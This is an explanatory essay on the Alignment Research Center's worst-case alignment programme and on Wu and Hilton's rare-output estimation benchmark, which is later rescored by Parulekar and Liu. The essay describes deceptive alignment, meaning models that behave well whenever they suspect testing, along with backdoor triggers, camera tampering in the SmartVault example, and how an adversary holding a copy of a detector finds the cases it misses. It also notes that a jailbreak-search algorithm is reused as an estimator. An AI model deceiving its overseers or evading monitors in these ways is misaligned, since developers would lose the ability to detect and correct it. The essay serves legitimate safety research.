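# Whether tractable proxy problems stay faithful to worst-case alignment goals

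## What is the worst-case goal, and what would keep a smaller problem faithful to it?

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Developers check their systems largely by running a model on many inputs, looking at the results, and training away the bad behaviour they find. A model that passes all of these tests may still fail on an input nobody tried. Some alignment researchers therefore pursue a *worst-case goal*, which requires a method to succeed on every model and every input that an adversary could supply, including a model that hides its intentions. No experiment can cover every model and every input, so these researchers also study *proxy problems*, which are smaller questions with measurable answers. They hope that solving these will help with the original problem. Much of this work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC).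 The risk is that a proxy problem may have a good solution that doesn't address what makes the original problem hard.

Testing can miss worst-case behaviours partly because a model gets far more queries in use than in testing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* points out that when people query a model billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviours will occur. Suppose a model misbehaves on one query in a billion, and its developer tests it on a million. The test has about one chance in a thousand of revealing the fault, but at a billion queries a day, the deployed model misbehaves about once a day.

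Developers can improve on random testing with *adversarial training*, in which a red team (people or programs playing the attacker) searches for inputs that make the model behave badly, and the developer trains the model until those inputs no longer do so. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives three ways this can fall short. Ordinary users may give the model kinds of input that the red team never tried. An attacker may search more extensively than the red team did. And a capable model may behave well whenever it suspects it is being trained or tested, while intending to act otherwise later, which is called *deceptive alignment*. ARC worries most about deceptive alignment because more testing of the same kind may not reveal it.

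### The builder and the breaker

ARC's answer was to do much of the work on paper, as a game between a builder and a breaker, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker then proposes a test case, which is one way the trained model might work inside. The builder describes the good behaviour the strategy should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad model that the same training could have produced instead. The builder may reply that the breaker's scenario contradicts itself, or that training would find the good model after all. If the reply fails, the strategy fails too, however unlikely the scenario, and the builder starts again.

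The running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond with sensors and actuators. An AI system predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. The video may look good because the diamond is safe, or because the actions swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

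The builder first proposes training an extra part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can label only the scenes they understand, so the reporter trains on easy scenes, and the builder hopes it will also answer honestly on hard ones. The builder wants a reporter that translates the model's picture of the world into human terms. The breaker describes a second possible reporter, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Both reporters give the same answers on the easy scenes, so the training data cannot favour the honest one. On a scene where the tampering fools people, the second reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

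Later rounds follow the same pattern but are more elaborate. The builder lets a human operator tamper with the vault in ways that fool other humans, and has the operator supply the labels. The breaker answers with a reporter that reasons as well as possible within human concepts. It catches everything the operator could invent but misses an attack that depends on physics no human knows. The builder then gives the humans AI assistants to help them understand more. The breaker replies that ordinary training may acquire some kinds of knowledge far more efficiently than any process humans can follow. If so, the assistants would require more resources than the system they are supposed to check.

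"Every model" means every model about which the breaker can tell a story that contradicts neither itself nor what is known about the world. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) accepted that plausibility is a matter of degree. He gave the extreme example of a model that predicts the world by simulating something like atoms, with no explicit idea of people or diamonds. He then noticed that this story was inconsistent, since a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer. But he counted a weaker version, in which the model merely uses concepts that are alien to humans, as a real obstacle. At the end of the process, he expected at best convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a hole, not a literal proof of safety.

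Christiano had two main reasons for accepting such a high standard. First, a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail soon after they become able to, perhaps with little warning. Second, the high standard can make research faster, because a failure story for a toy case is quicker to produce than an account of how a real system behaves. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no visible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent, and gave roughly even odds that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work mattered.

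The Alignment Research Center acknowledges a serious drawback of this method, which is that it may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, is not a search for models that fool their makers. If it reliably produces honest reporters because of how real networks learn, then the simple strategy works, even though the game rejects it on the first move. Christiano's defence is that a technique that fails on simple, tidy minds is unlikely to succeed on complicated ones. He argued that a messier model is more likely to have *some* component with a convenient property, but less likely to have the property in *every* component. This is a fair reply to people who find the toy models too crude. It is less convincing against the view that training reliably favours certain kinds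 of model, because the game ignores by design how often different models arise. Experiments on present models cannot settle the matter alone, since the tendency might not last as models grow.

### The parts of the programme

The SmartVault illustrates the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which is how to train a model to report what it knows rather than what a person would think. ARC restricts the problem to cases without philosophical ambiguity. To win a round, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. All three conditions hold when a model reports that the diamond is safe even though it predicts that the camera will show a diamond only because a convincing fake will be there. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for solutions that followed the report, described ELK as unsolved in the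 worst case and added that such situations may or may not arise in practice.

A *heuristic argument* is a reasoned estimate that falls short of proof and can change when someone points out an overlooked fact. It starts from the *presumption of independence*, which treats quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. Take twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13. A number near n is prime with probability of about 1/ln n. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, the chance that both are prime would be about 1/(ln n)². The sum of those chances over all n is infinite, so there should be infinitely many pairs. But every prime n above 2 is odd, which makes n + 2 odd as well and doubles the estimate. Accounting for divisibility by three then cuts the new figure by a quarter. These corrections change the estimate but not the conclusion, which remains unproved.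 ARC wants arguments of this kind about neural networks because it regards full proof as too strict a standard there.

*Low probability estimation* applies the idea to rare failures. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines the task using a model M, an *input distribution* D that gives every possible input a probability, and a test C that returns 1 if an output has the property in question and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x comes from D, using far less computation than it would take to sample until the event happens. In the application that motivates the work, C is a catastrophe detector, but in ARC's experiments it only checks whether a small language model's next token (a word or piece of a word) is one particular token.

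An estimator may use values computed inside the model, such as activations and logits. *Activations* are the numbers that a network's units compute between input and output. *Logits* are the scores that a language model gives to each possible next token before it outputs one. Either can carry information about an event that never happens in the sample. In one of ARC's illustrations, a detector fires only if an output is extreme in 20 directions at once, and the internal features that push it that way are each active one time in a hundred. Treating the features as independent gives a probability of (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

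Estimating the probability of an output can be easy even when finding an input that produces it is infeasible. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a standard hash function that scrambles its input into 256 bits that look random. A red team would have no practical way to find an input that produces one chosen output, but treating the output as random gives a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. ARC hopes for estimators that can do the same with a treacherous model, so that a developer would no longer need the exact input that triggers the bad behaviour. The talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that it might be enough to find a distribution in which the trigger occurs with some probability that the estimator can detect.

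*Mechanistic anomaly detection* addresses camera tampering more directly. On inputs that people trust, the vault's camera shows a diamond because a diamond is there. On a new input, it may show the same picture because someone has hacked the camera. A detector that could tell these causes apart would flag the hack without anyone having to understand it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later, personal account by an ARC researcher, describes this hope as sensible enough in English but reports that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

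*A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) includes a diagram of how these parts connect. The diagram puts two problems directly under the overall aim of building systems that try to do what their operators want: ELK, and keeping a system aligned on inputs unlike those it trained on. Low probability estimation should help with unfamiliar inputs. Telling mechanisms apart, for which anomaly detection is the leading candidate, should help with ELK and perhaps with unfamiliar inputs too. Heuristic arguments are at the root of the diagram and should supply the tools for both low probability estimation and telling mechanisms apart.

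An arrow in the diagram means only that solving one problem *should help* solve another. In some places every subproblem needs a solution, and in others any one would do. At the root, heuristic arguments can work in the worst case only if every possible behaviour of a network has an explanation of the right kind. ARC calls this requirement the no-coincidence principle, and a counterexample could block the approach. An experiment on rare tokens in a small model is several arrows away from the worst-case goal, so a good score counts towards that goal only if each of those arrows holds.

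### Every adversary, an average, or a list

People can mean at least three things when they say a method works. A stands for the method, M for a model and x for an input.

- *Every adversary*: there is a method A such that, for every model M and input x the adversary may choose, A succeeds.
- *On average*: when M and x come from a fixed distribution, A succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε.
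- *A fixed list*: A succeeds on the n cases (M₁, x₁), …, (Mₙ, xₙ).

In the worst-case version, the defender fixes a method first, and the adversary then chooses a model with full knowledge of that method. Requiring only that some method work for each model is a much weaker goal, because the defender can tailor the method to each model after learning where the danger is.

A method that succeeds against every adversary also succeeds on average and on any list of test cases, as long as the adversary could have chosen those cases. The reverse inferences are harder. To infer average success from success on a list, the cases must be independent draws from the distribution of interest, and nobody may have tuned the method on them. Even then the inference is imprecise, because a detector that misses 1 per cent of bad cases has about a one in twenty chance of catching all 300 bad cases on a list (0.99³⁰⁰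 ≈ 0.05). Inferring worst-case success from average success is harder still.

A detector that misses exactly 1 per cent of randomly drawn bad cases is good by most standards, but an adversary with a copy of it can find a case it misses by drawing from the same distribution and testing each case on the copy. This takes 100 tries on average, and 459 tries are enough to succeed with probability above 99 per cent. The adversary can then submit that case repeatedly, and the detector will miss it every time, even though its average miss rate on random bad cases is still 1 per cent.

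The adversary in this example needs to be able to try cases without penalty and reuse a case that worked, and it needs the detector to stay the same in the meantime. Without these conditions, the average miss rate is a better guide to the risk. If a single alarm ends the game and the adversary has one attempt, no copy of the detector and no other clue to its weak spots, its chance of getting through is 1 per cent. A smaller miss rate also helps against an adversary with limited resources. At one miss in a trillion, blind search takes about a trillion tries, though a cleverer search may need far fewer.

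An average becomes a true guarantee when the distribution gives every possible input a probability of at least w and the total probability of failure is below w, because then no input can fail. ARC has something like this in mind when it proposes a distribution "wide enough" to put some probability, however small, on anything the model might encounter in deployment. But w can be extremely small. A uniform distribution over inputs of just 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, gives each input a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, so the failure probability would have to be provably lower than that. For deceptive models, ARC relies on a less strict argument that they would slip up much more often than honest models would cause a catastrophe by accident, so a rough estimate could tell the two apart.

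### Checking a proxy

Benchmark researchers describe part of this problem in terms of *construct validity*, the degree to which a score supports claims about the thing it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where testers wanted to measure traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles presenting these benchmarks offered any evidence that they measured what they claimed to, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and alignment benchmarks often relied on contested definitions. These figures are somewhat noisy, since pairs of reviewers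 who coded the same articles agreed only moderately.

One of their examples is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues judged it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but cautioned that models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because they were trained on the published ones. They were more doubtful that its scores are evidence of logical reasoning in general. Similarly, an experiment on one of ARC's proxies can be a sound measure of how well methods estimate rare tokens in small models but a poor measure of progress against deceptive models.

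However, better construct validity would not be enough for the worst-case goal. A central recommendation of the review is to sample test items that represent the whole range of the task. Even perfect sampling would only measure average performance, and the detector in the example above already had an excellent average. The worst-case goal therefore requires four further checks.

Who chooses the test cases, and when, affects how faithful the smaller problem is. Cases that a designer writes before any method exists form a fixed list, while randomly drawn cases measure average performance. Only someone who picks the case after seeing the method reproduces the adversary of the original problem. ARC's formal game about backdoors (hidden changes that make a model misbehave on a trigger) combines these approaches, since an attacker designs the corruption but the trigger is random. Even well-meaning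 designers make choices that skew the results. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark built from a no-calculator exam, where the examiners had picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the scores would not predict how models handle larger numbers.

A *baseline* tests whether a method can do well on the proxy without the idea the proxy was supposed to test. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) found that importance sampling, which steers sampling towards inputs likely to produce the rare output, beat methods that extrapolate from a model's internal values. Training against an importance sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, which developers already had, so importance sampling serves as the baseline here. When a baseline wins, the new idea may be bad, or the proxy may have left out the circumstances in which the idea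 is needed, as a benchmark with no hash-like behaviour would. To tell which, researchers need more than the score. They need to check whether the new method does any better on a case where the baseline must fail.

Scoring raises a separate difficulty because the right answers may be available only in the laboratory. ARC could score its estimates of rare tokens because the true probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which can be measured with a very large number of samples. Nobody could check an estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ that way. In the SmartVault, nobody knows whether the camera shows what really happened. A designer can keep hidden answers to score the work, provided they don't influence the method. If a researcher uses them, for instance, to set a detector's threshold or correct an estimator's systematic errors, the method has received help that it will not have in use.

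The last check is whether a solution would fit back into the argument that made the proxy worth studying. ARC's plan is to estimate the probability that a model causes a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Besides an accurate estimator, this plan needs a catastrophe detector that catches a fair share of real catastrophes and still lets a useful model operate with almost no alarms. ARC says it does not know how to build one. Training a model to lower the estimate also rewards any change that lowers it, including changes that hide the danger from the estimator without reducing it. An estimator that was accurate on every benchmark model may therefore fail during this training, because the benchmark models were not optimised against it.

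## How does the rare-output benchmark work, and why did search methods win it?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released its first experimental paper, Wu and Hilton's study of rare outputs, in October 2024, and it appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The study turned low probability estimation into a benchmark with a fixed task, a fixed budget and known answers. Methods that search for triggering inputs scored best, although ARC had taken up the problem hoping to avoid such a search.

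### The task and its known answers

The models are transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, but very small ones, with one, two and four layers. A model M reads a string of tokens and gives each of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary a logit. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit as the output, so the same input always gives the same result. For an input distribution D and a target token t, the task is to estimate

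P = Pr_{x∼D}[M(x) = t].

The target is an ordinary token picked at random. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton's example was "tree".

The benchmark uses eight input distributions. Within each one, all inputs have the same number of tokens, and the token at each position is drawn independently of the others. *Hex* produces strings of hexadecimal characters, and *colon* produces random Python tokens with a colon at the end. Inputs from *caps* start with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continue in capital letters and punctuation, while *english* strings together unrelated English words. Because the tokens are independent, the inputs hardly ever form a sensible sentence or program. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for the final test, which limited how far they could tailor a method to the benchmark.

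The benchmark's correct answers come from running each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution and counting how often the model ranked each token highest. The benchmark uses 256 tokens picked at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, except on *hex*, which had fewer than 256 to choose from. Tokens at the top of this range come up about 43,000 times, so their counts are precise, but the rarest come up only about four times, so their measured probabilities could easily be wrong by half.

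The methods under test were limited to far fewer runs of the model, about 2¹⁶ (65,536). Naive sampling, which reports the fraction of random inputs that produce the target, is nearly useless with so few runs because it would return zero for most targets. A token with probability 10⁻⁵ has a 48 per cent chance of appearing at least once. At 10⁻⁷ the chance is below 1 per cent, and at 10⁻⁹ it is about one in 15,000.

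### Searching for inputs that produce the target

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the target is more common, and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability of input x under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the new one, then

P = E_{x∼q}[ (p(x)/q(x)) · 1[M(x) = t] ],

where the last factor is 1 if the model outputs t and 0 otherwise.

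Suppose a model outputs t only when two particular positions hold two particular tokens, and each token has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in its position. Then P is 10⁻⁸. If q raises each chance to one in ten, one sampled input in a hundred triggers the output, and each hit gets a weight of (10⁻⁴/10⁻¹)² = 10⁻⁶. The average is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸, which equals P. The budget of 65,536 runs yields about 650 hits.

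Finding a good q is difficult. If a second, unrelated pair of tokens also triggers the output and q does not favour it, the sample will probably contain no examples of that pair. The estimate will then be about half the true value, and nothing in the sample will show that it is too low. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton said that the ideal q would make all the triggering inputs more common by the same factor. An estimator needs to cover these inputs broadly. Hilton saw this as a difference from adversarial training, where people may be looking only for one kind of failure found by one kind of attacker.

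Wu and Hilton built two importance samplers. *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* (ITGIS) keeps the positions independent but makes helpful tokens more likely. At position i it uses

q_i(x_i) ∝ p_i(x_i) · exp(s_i(x_i)/T),

where p_i is the original distribution at that position and s_i(x_i) is a score for putting token x_i there. The score comes from the gradient of the target's logit, which gives a linear estimate of how much that logit would rise if x_i replaced the token now in place. ITGIS averages the gradient over inputs drawn from q itself, so it has to improve the scores and q together.

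The temperature T controls how strongly the method favours high-scoring tokens. A very high T hardly changes the original distribution, while a very low T puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. For any given scores and T, this choice of q best balances a high average score against staying close to the original distribution. Specifically, it maximises the average score minus T times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

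ITGIS fails when a token's effect depends on its neighbours. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a target whose logit is high only when the last two tokens of the input are the same. No single token helps on its own in that case, so the average scores give little guidance.

*Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) avoids this problem by scoring whole inputs. It uses

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T),

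where M_t(x) is the target's logit on input x. This q can favour matching pairs without favouring any one token. However, nobody can draw from it directly, because turning these values into probabilities would mean adding them up over every possible input. MHIS instead takes a random walk from input to input. At each step it picks a position at random, computes the gradient there, and proposes a replacement token, favouring those that should raise the target's logit. It then accepts or rejects the proposal by a rule (the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm) which ensures that, in the long run, the walk visits each input in proportion to q. An input's weight in the final estimate is proportional to exp(−M_t(x)/T), which cancels the preference for inputs with a high target logit.

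MHIS proposes replacements with a method from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks (prompts that make a model break its own rules). The sampler that did best on the larger models is therefore an attack algorithm converted into an estimator.

### Extrapolating from the model's internal values

The other two methods run the model on ordinary random inputs, fit a distribution to its activations or logits, and estimate the rare event's probability from that distribution, so they never need an input that produces the target.

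*Gaussian Logit Difference* (GLD) is the simpler one, and Alignment Research Center researchers meant it only as a baseline. For each sampled input, it records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit:

Δ(x) = M_t(x) − max_i M_i(x).

This difference is never positive, and it equals zero exactly when the target ranks first. GLD computes the mean and standard deviation of Δ, treats Δ as if it followed a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and uses the area under the curve at or above zero as its estimate. In practice, it uses a slightly different formula that gives nearly the same result in the tail.

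Small errors in the fit greatly change the estimated probability this far from the mean. If zero lies 5 standard deviations above the mean, the normal curve gives a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. At 5.5 standard deviations it gives 2 × 10⁻⁸, 15 times smaller. GLD is therefore useful only if the real values follow a normal curve closely in a region where there is no data.

Hilton explained in *Low probability estimation* that he and Wu began with normal fits of this kind, but found that the bulk of the distribution predicted its tails poorly. The useful part of those attempts was splitting the logits into two pieces, which led to *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD), a method he admitted looks a little ad hoc.

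1. Run the model on n random inputs and, for each one, record the 512 activations from which the model computes its logits in a final linear step.
2. Whiten these vectors, which means shifting and rescaling them so that their coordinates all have the same variance and no correlation with each other.
3. Choose a direction d for the target token, and split each whitened vector u into a part a that lies along d and a part b that contains the rest.
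4. Pair every a with every b to make n² synthetic vectors, and report the fraction of them that would put the target on top.

In symbols, the estimate is

(1/n²) · #{(i, j) : a⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ʲ⁾ ∈ S},

where # counts the pairs in the braces and S is the set of activation vectors for which t has the highest logit. With n = 2¹⁶, there are 2³² synthetic vectors, as many as the real inputs behind the benchmark's right answers. QLD does not have to check them one by one. For a fixed b, each rival token sets a linear limit on where a may lie along d, so the values of a that put the target on top form a single interval. Once the a values are in order, counting those inside the interval is quick, and the total cost grows only slightly faster than n.

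QLD's advantage is easiest to see when the rare event splits evenly. Suppose P is 10⁻⁸, and the target ranks first only when a and b both take unusual values, each independently with probability 10⁻⁴. Naive sampling needs about 10⁸ inputs, on average, to produce both at once. QLD needs only about 10⁴, because a sample of that size should contain one unusual a and one unusual b, and QLD will pair them even if they came from different inputs. The number of samples needed grows as P^(−1/2) instead of P^(−1). When the split is uneven, the rarer part takes more samples to find and so determines the number needed. In one uneven split that Wu and Hilton also worked out, that number grows as P^(−5/9), or about 28,000 samples for the same P. If one part accounts for all of the rarity, QLD needs about as many samples as naive sampling.

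The choice of d therefore matters. After trial and error, the researchers chose the direction of the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output t. They had no proof that this direction would split the event evenly.

Whitening also doesn't make the two parts independent, because it only removes correlation. Suppose that one input in a thousand makes both a and b extreme, with signs that vary independently. The two parts are then uncorrelated, but QLD would treat them as independent and estimate that both are extreme on only one input in a million. Other kinds of dependence can make the estimate too high. QLD applies the presumption of independence but lacks a step for revising it when it is wrong, which the theory of heuristic arguments requires.

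### How the estimates scored

Ordinary squared error would be a poor way to score such small numbers, because answering zero every time would look almost perfect. Wu and Hilton used the *Itakura–Saito loss*, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability P to the estimate P̂:

L = P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1.

The loss is zero when the estimate is exact. It is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who is unsure of P gets the best expected score by honestly reporting their average estimate. It also penalizes underestimates more than overestimates by the same factor. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, while one ten times too high gives 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4.

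The search methods often return zero for the rarest tokens, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton passed each method's estimates through a fitted curve, x ↦ ax^c + b, before scoring. They chose the constants a, b and c to minimise the loss, with a leave-one-out procedure that scores each token using a curve fitted to the others. The fit replaces zeros with a small positive number and corrects some of a method's consistent bias. Fitting the curve requires the true probabilities of many rare tokens, which nobody would have in a real application. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to the fitting step for this reason and also found that the ranking of methods can depend on which loss is used.

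The fit also explains why the benchmark compares every method with a constant. If naive sampling returns zero for every token, the best the fit can do is give them all the same number, so the best constant stands in for naive sampling. These are the average losses on the four-layer model:

| Method | How it makes its estimate | Average loss | Reduction relative to the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
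| Best constant | Gives the same number for every token | 2.62 | – |
| GLD | Fits a normal curve to the target's logit gap | 2.48 | 5% |
| QLD | Recombines two parts of the final activations | 2.16 | 18% |
| ITGIS | Searches with independent tokens | 1.92 | 27% |
| MHIS | Searches with a random walk | 1.48 | 44% |

None of these scores is very good. A method would have a loss of 1.48 if its estimates were always 3.8 times too low or always 11 times too high, before any fit, which would correct such a consistent error. The constant is also a weaker baseline than its loss might suggest. If the true probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, the best constant would be about 10⁻⁶, and its loss would be about 2.4 without any information about the individual tokens.

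On average, both search methods beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD, at all three model sizes. ITGIS was the better search method on the smaller models, and MHIS was better on the larger ones. The Alignment Research Center attributes this to larger models being harder to approximate with a linear function and more likely to respond to combinations of tokens. This explanation is plausible and fits how the two methods work, but a trend across models with one to four layers is weak evidence about models with dozens.

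Results also varied a good deal between distributions. Wu and Hilton report that *hex* favoured MHIS, while a distribution of Spanish tokens strongly favoured ITGIS. When Hilton presented the results in *Low probability estimation*, a listener asked about the huge spread in QLD's losses across distributions. Hilton answered that some distributions may be much harder than others. Because there were only eight distributions and the results differed so much between them, the averages are a weak guide to which method would do best on a new one.

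### Why search came out ahead

GLD, the simplest method that uses logits, barely beat a constant estimate, so a trivial statistical trick did not solve the benchmark. QLD, the method closest to ARC's theory, did extract information that naive sampling misses, but it lost to methods that, like a red team, find inputs on which the model produces the target.

Search methods probably won partly because these inputs were not hard to find. Nothing in a small transformer trained on ordinary text is designed to hide the conditions under which it outputs "tree". The gradient gives a rough estimate of how much swapping a token will change the target's logit, so a search can raise that logit in small steps.

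QLD's performance levelled off when Wu and Hilton gave it more samples. The remaining error probably comes from treating a and b as independent, because extra samples reduce random noise but cannot correct a false assumption.

The compute budget also favoured the search methods. GLD and QLD can use one set of samples for every target token, whereas ITGIS and MHIS need a new search for each one. At 2¹⁶ runs for each of 256 tokens, a search method uses about 17 million model runs per distribution. It also makes backward passes to compute gradients, which the headline figure does not count. Counting all of this would make the search methods look less efficient, but it might not have changed the ranking, since QLD had stopped benefiting from more samples.

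The competing methods also did not divide as clearly as their labels suggest into those that look inside a model and those that treat it as a black box. In *Low probability estimation*, a listener pointed out that QLD seemed to use only the model's outputs. Hilton replied that it works on the last hidden layer, one linear step away from the logits, and that the search methods use gradients, which also depend on the model's internals. He called the division a little arbitrary. He hopes for methods that make much more use of the intermediate layers. QLD's defeat is therefore evidence against one rough method that uses only the end of the network, but it provides little evidence about methods that trace how a behaviour arises inside it.

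But search also had room to improve. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its samplers were relatively simple and that more advanced ones, such as Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, might have done better. Its researchers did not build these because they were more interested in activation extrapolation. Another candidate had existed since 2018, when Webb, Rainforth and colleagues published *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. Their method estimates how often a network breaks a stated rule, and their examples include a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from a collision.

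Webb and colleagues give every input a score s(x), which is zero or more when the network breaks the rule. Their method, *adaptive multi-level splitting*, starts with random inputs and sets a threshold that only a fixed fraction of them, say the top tenth, reach. It discards the rest, copies the survivors to restore the original number, and makes random changes to the copies while keeping their scores above the threshold. It repeats this with higher thresholds until the threshold reaches zero. The method estimates the probability of a failure as the product of the fractions that survived. If a tenth survive each round, an event with probability 10⁻⁸ takes eight rounds, and each round only has to estimate a probability of one in ten.

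The procedure might never end if the network cannot break the rule, so Webb and colleagues stop it when the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold and report zero. Any violation the method finds proves that the rule can be broken, but a report of zero is only a statistical judgement, which may be wrong if the search went to the wrong part of the input space. The Alignment Research Center notes that this method could be adapted to language models, but it would still have to search for inputs that trigger the behaviour.

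### Why ARC still prefers methods that do not search

In response to their own result, Wu and Hilton argue that importance sampling leads back to adversarial training. Like adversarial training, training against the importance sampling estimate misses inputs that the search cannot find, because those inputs contribute nothing to the estimate. Activation extrapolation does not depend on finding such inputs. In their conference slides, they call it "non-constructive", since it can indicate that a behaviour is possible without producing an example.

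ARC's preference predates the paper. A month earlier, the Alignment Research Center had published a theoretical post on estimating tail risk without evaluating the model on concrete inputs. Still, the reply implies a limit to the benchmark, because if the designers do not expect the best-scoring method to help with the worst case, a good score is not in itself progress towards the worst case. A researcher who improved MHIS would score higher and produce a better red-teaming tool. Hilton saw some value in that, and said in *Low probability estimation* that the team had put a lot of effort into the search methods because they could be useful even if they fail in the worst case.

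*Latent adversarial training*, an existing way to make models more robust, also avoids searching for inputs. Developers look for changes to the activations that cause bad behaviour and train against those, without asking which input would produce them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) notes the similarity to its own approach and interprets the method as sampling from a simple model of the activations, in which normally distributed noise is added to the observed values. The idea that distinguishes ARC's programme is therefore that a method can use the network's structure to work out how likely the bad activations are.

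### A case where search must fail

ARC's main argument that search is not enough uses a model that computes SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the input changes about half of the output bits, with no pattern that anyone knows how to exploit. An input whose hash nearly matches the target is therefore no closer than any other to an input that matches it exactly, so search can't make gradual progress. ITGIS and MHIS would return zero. Adaptive multi-level splitting would also fail, because once its inputs matched the first 20 bits of the target, almost every random change would destroy the match and the method could hardly find new inputs.

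The example shows that an estimator can succeed where search cannot, because treating the output bits as random still gives a good estimate. It does not show that QLD is such an estimator. QLD's smallest estimate above zero is 1/n², which is 2⁻³² at the benchmark's budget, so it would also return zero for a full hash. Getting the right answer requires splitting the output into 256 independent parts, rather than two, and knowing that this model allows it. The programmer who wrote the hash function knows that, but whether a general method could discover it from the weights of a trained network is a much harder question, which the benchmark does not test.

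The benchmark could have included an easier version of a hidden trigger, such as a small network that hashes its input and outputs the target only when the first 28 bits of the hash are all zero. The target's probability would be about 2⁻²⁸, or 4 × 10⁻⁹, which is within the benchmark's range. In 2³² random inputs the target would turn up about 16 times, enough to check an estimate roughly. A search with 2¹⁶ runs would almost certainly find nothing, while a method that recognised the bits as independent would get the right answer at once. This case would be artificial, but it would reward the ability that ARC says it wants. The tokens that Wu and Hilton drew at random from ordinary transformers do not obviously require that ability. The benchmark can therefore show that search works when triggers are easy to find, but not what happens when a model hides them, as a deceptive model might.

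### The limits of the setting

Wu and Hilton name two limitations. One is that every token position is independent, which rules out natural text, where each word depends on those before it. ITGIS cannot be defined without this assumption, and MHIS relies on it to propose new inputs efficiently. The Alignment Research Center suggests moving to inputs produced by a separate generative model, which would require changes to the search methods. GLD and QLD don't depend on how the inputs were produced and could run unchanged. In this respect, the independence assumption helped the search methods, which won the benchmark.

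The other limitation is that the rare behaviour is a single token. A developer worried about one particular token could block it with a filter, without knowing its probability. The behaviours that matter usually take many steps, as when a model forms a plan and carries it out. The Alignment Research Center points out that the formal definition is broader than it might seem. For instance, a model could count as writing buggy code if GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, answers "yes" when shown the code and asked whether it contains bugs. But estimating the probability of that event would mean analysing two models and everything the first one writes, not just one run of a four-layer network.

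A listener at *Low probability estimation* raised much the same worry, saying that real threats would probably be complex and interactive. Hilton agreed that an estimator would need to follow a model through many rounds of output, including any programs it ran and the results they returned. He said this sounded "scarily ambitious".

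## Does the ranking of methods survive a change in how the benchmark is scored?

The ranking does not survive a change of loss. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu reran the rare-output benchmark with a different loss, and the two search methods that had won in 2024 came last on all three models. The original result had counted against the Alignment Research Center (ARC). A reply in the forum thread *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper* referred to ARC's programme as "our agenda" and called the result negative because the method based on ARC's ideas had lost to the baseline, though it added that first experiments were not conclusive. Later work has also repeated the original ranking; *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, for example, cites importance sampling as the best-performing method.

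### Scoring the estimates as they are

Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities separately for each method and input distribution. Parulekar and Liu scored the estimates without this adjustment. They accept that a benchmark needs the true probabilities to score the estimates, but object to using them to improve the estimates first, since a developer would not have them.

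To do without the fit, they needed a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero, and they introduced the *Shifted-Power Bregman loss* (SPB) for this purpose. For a true probability P and an estimate P̂, it starts from

B(P, P̂) = ∫ (t − P) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from P to P̂.

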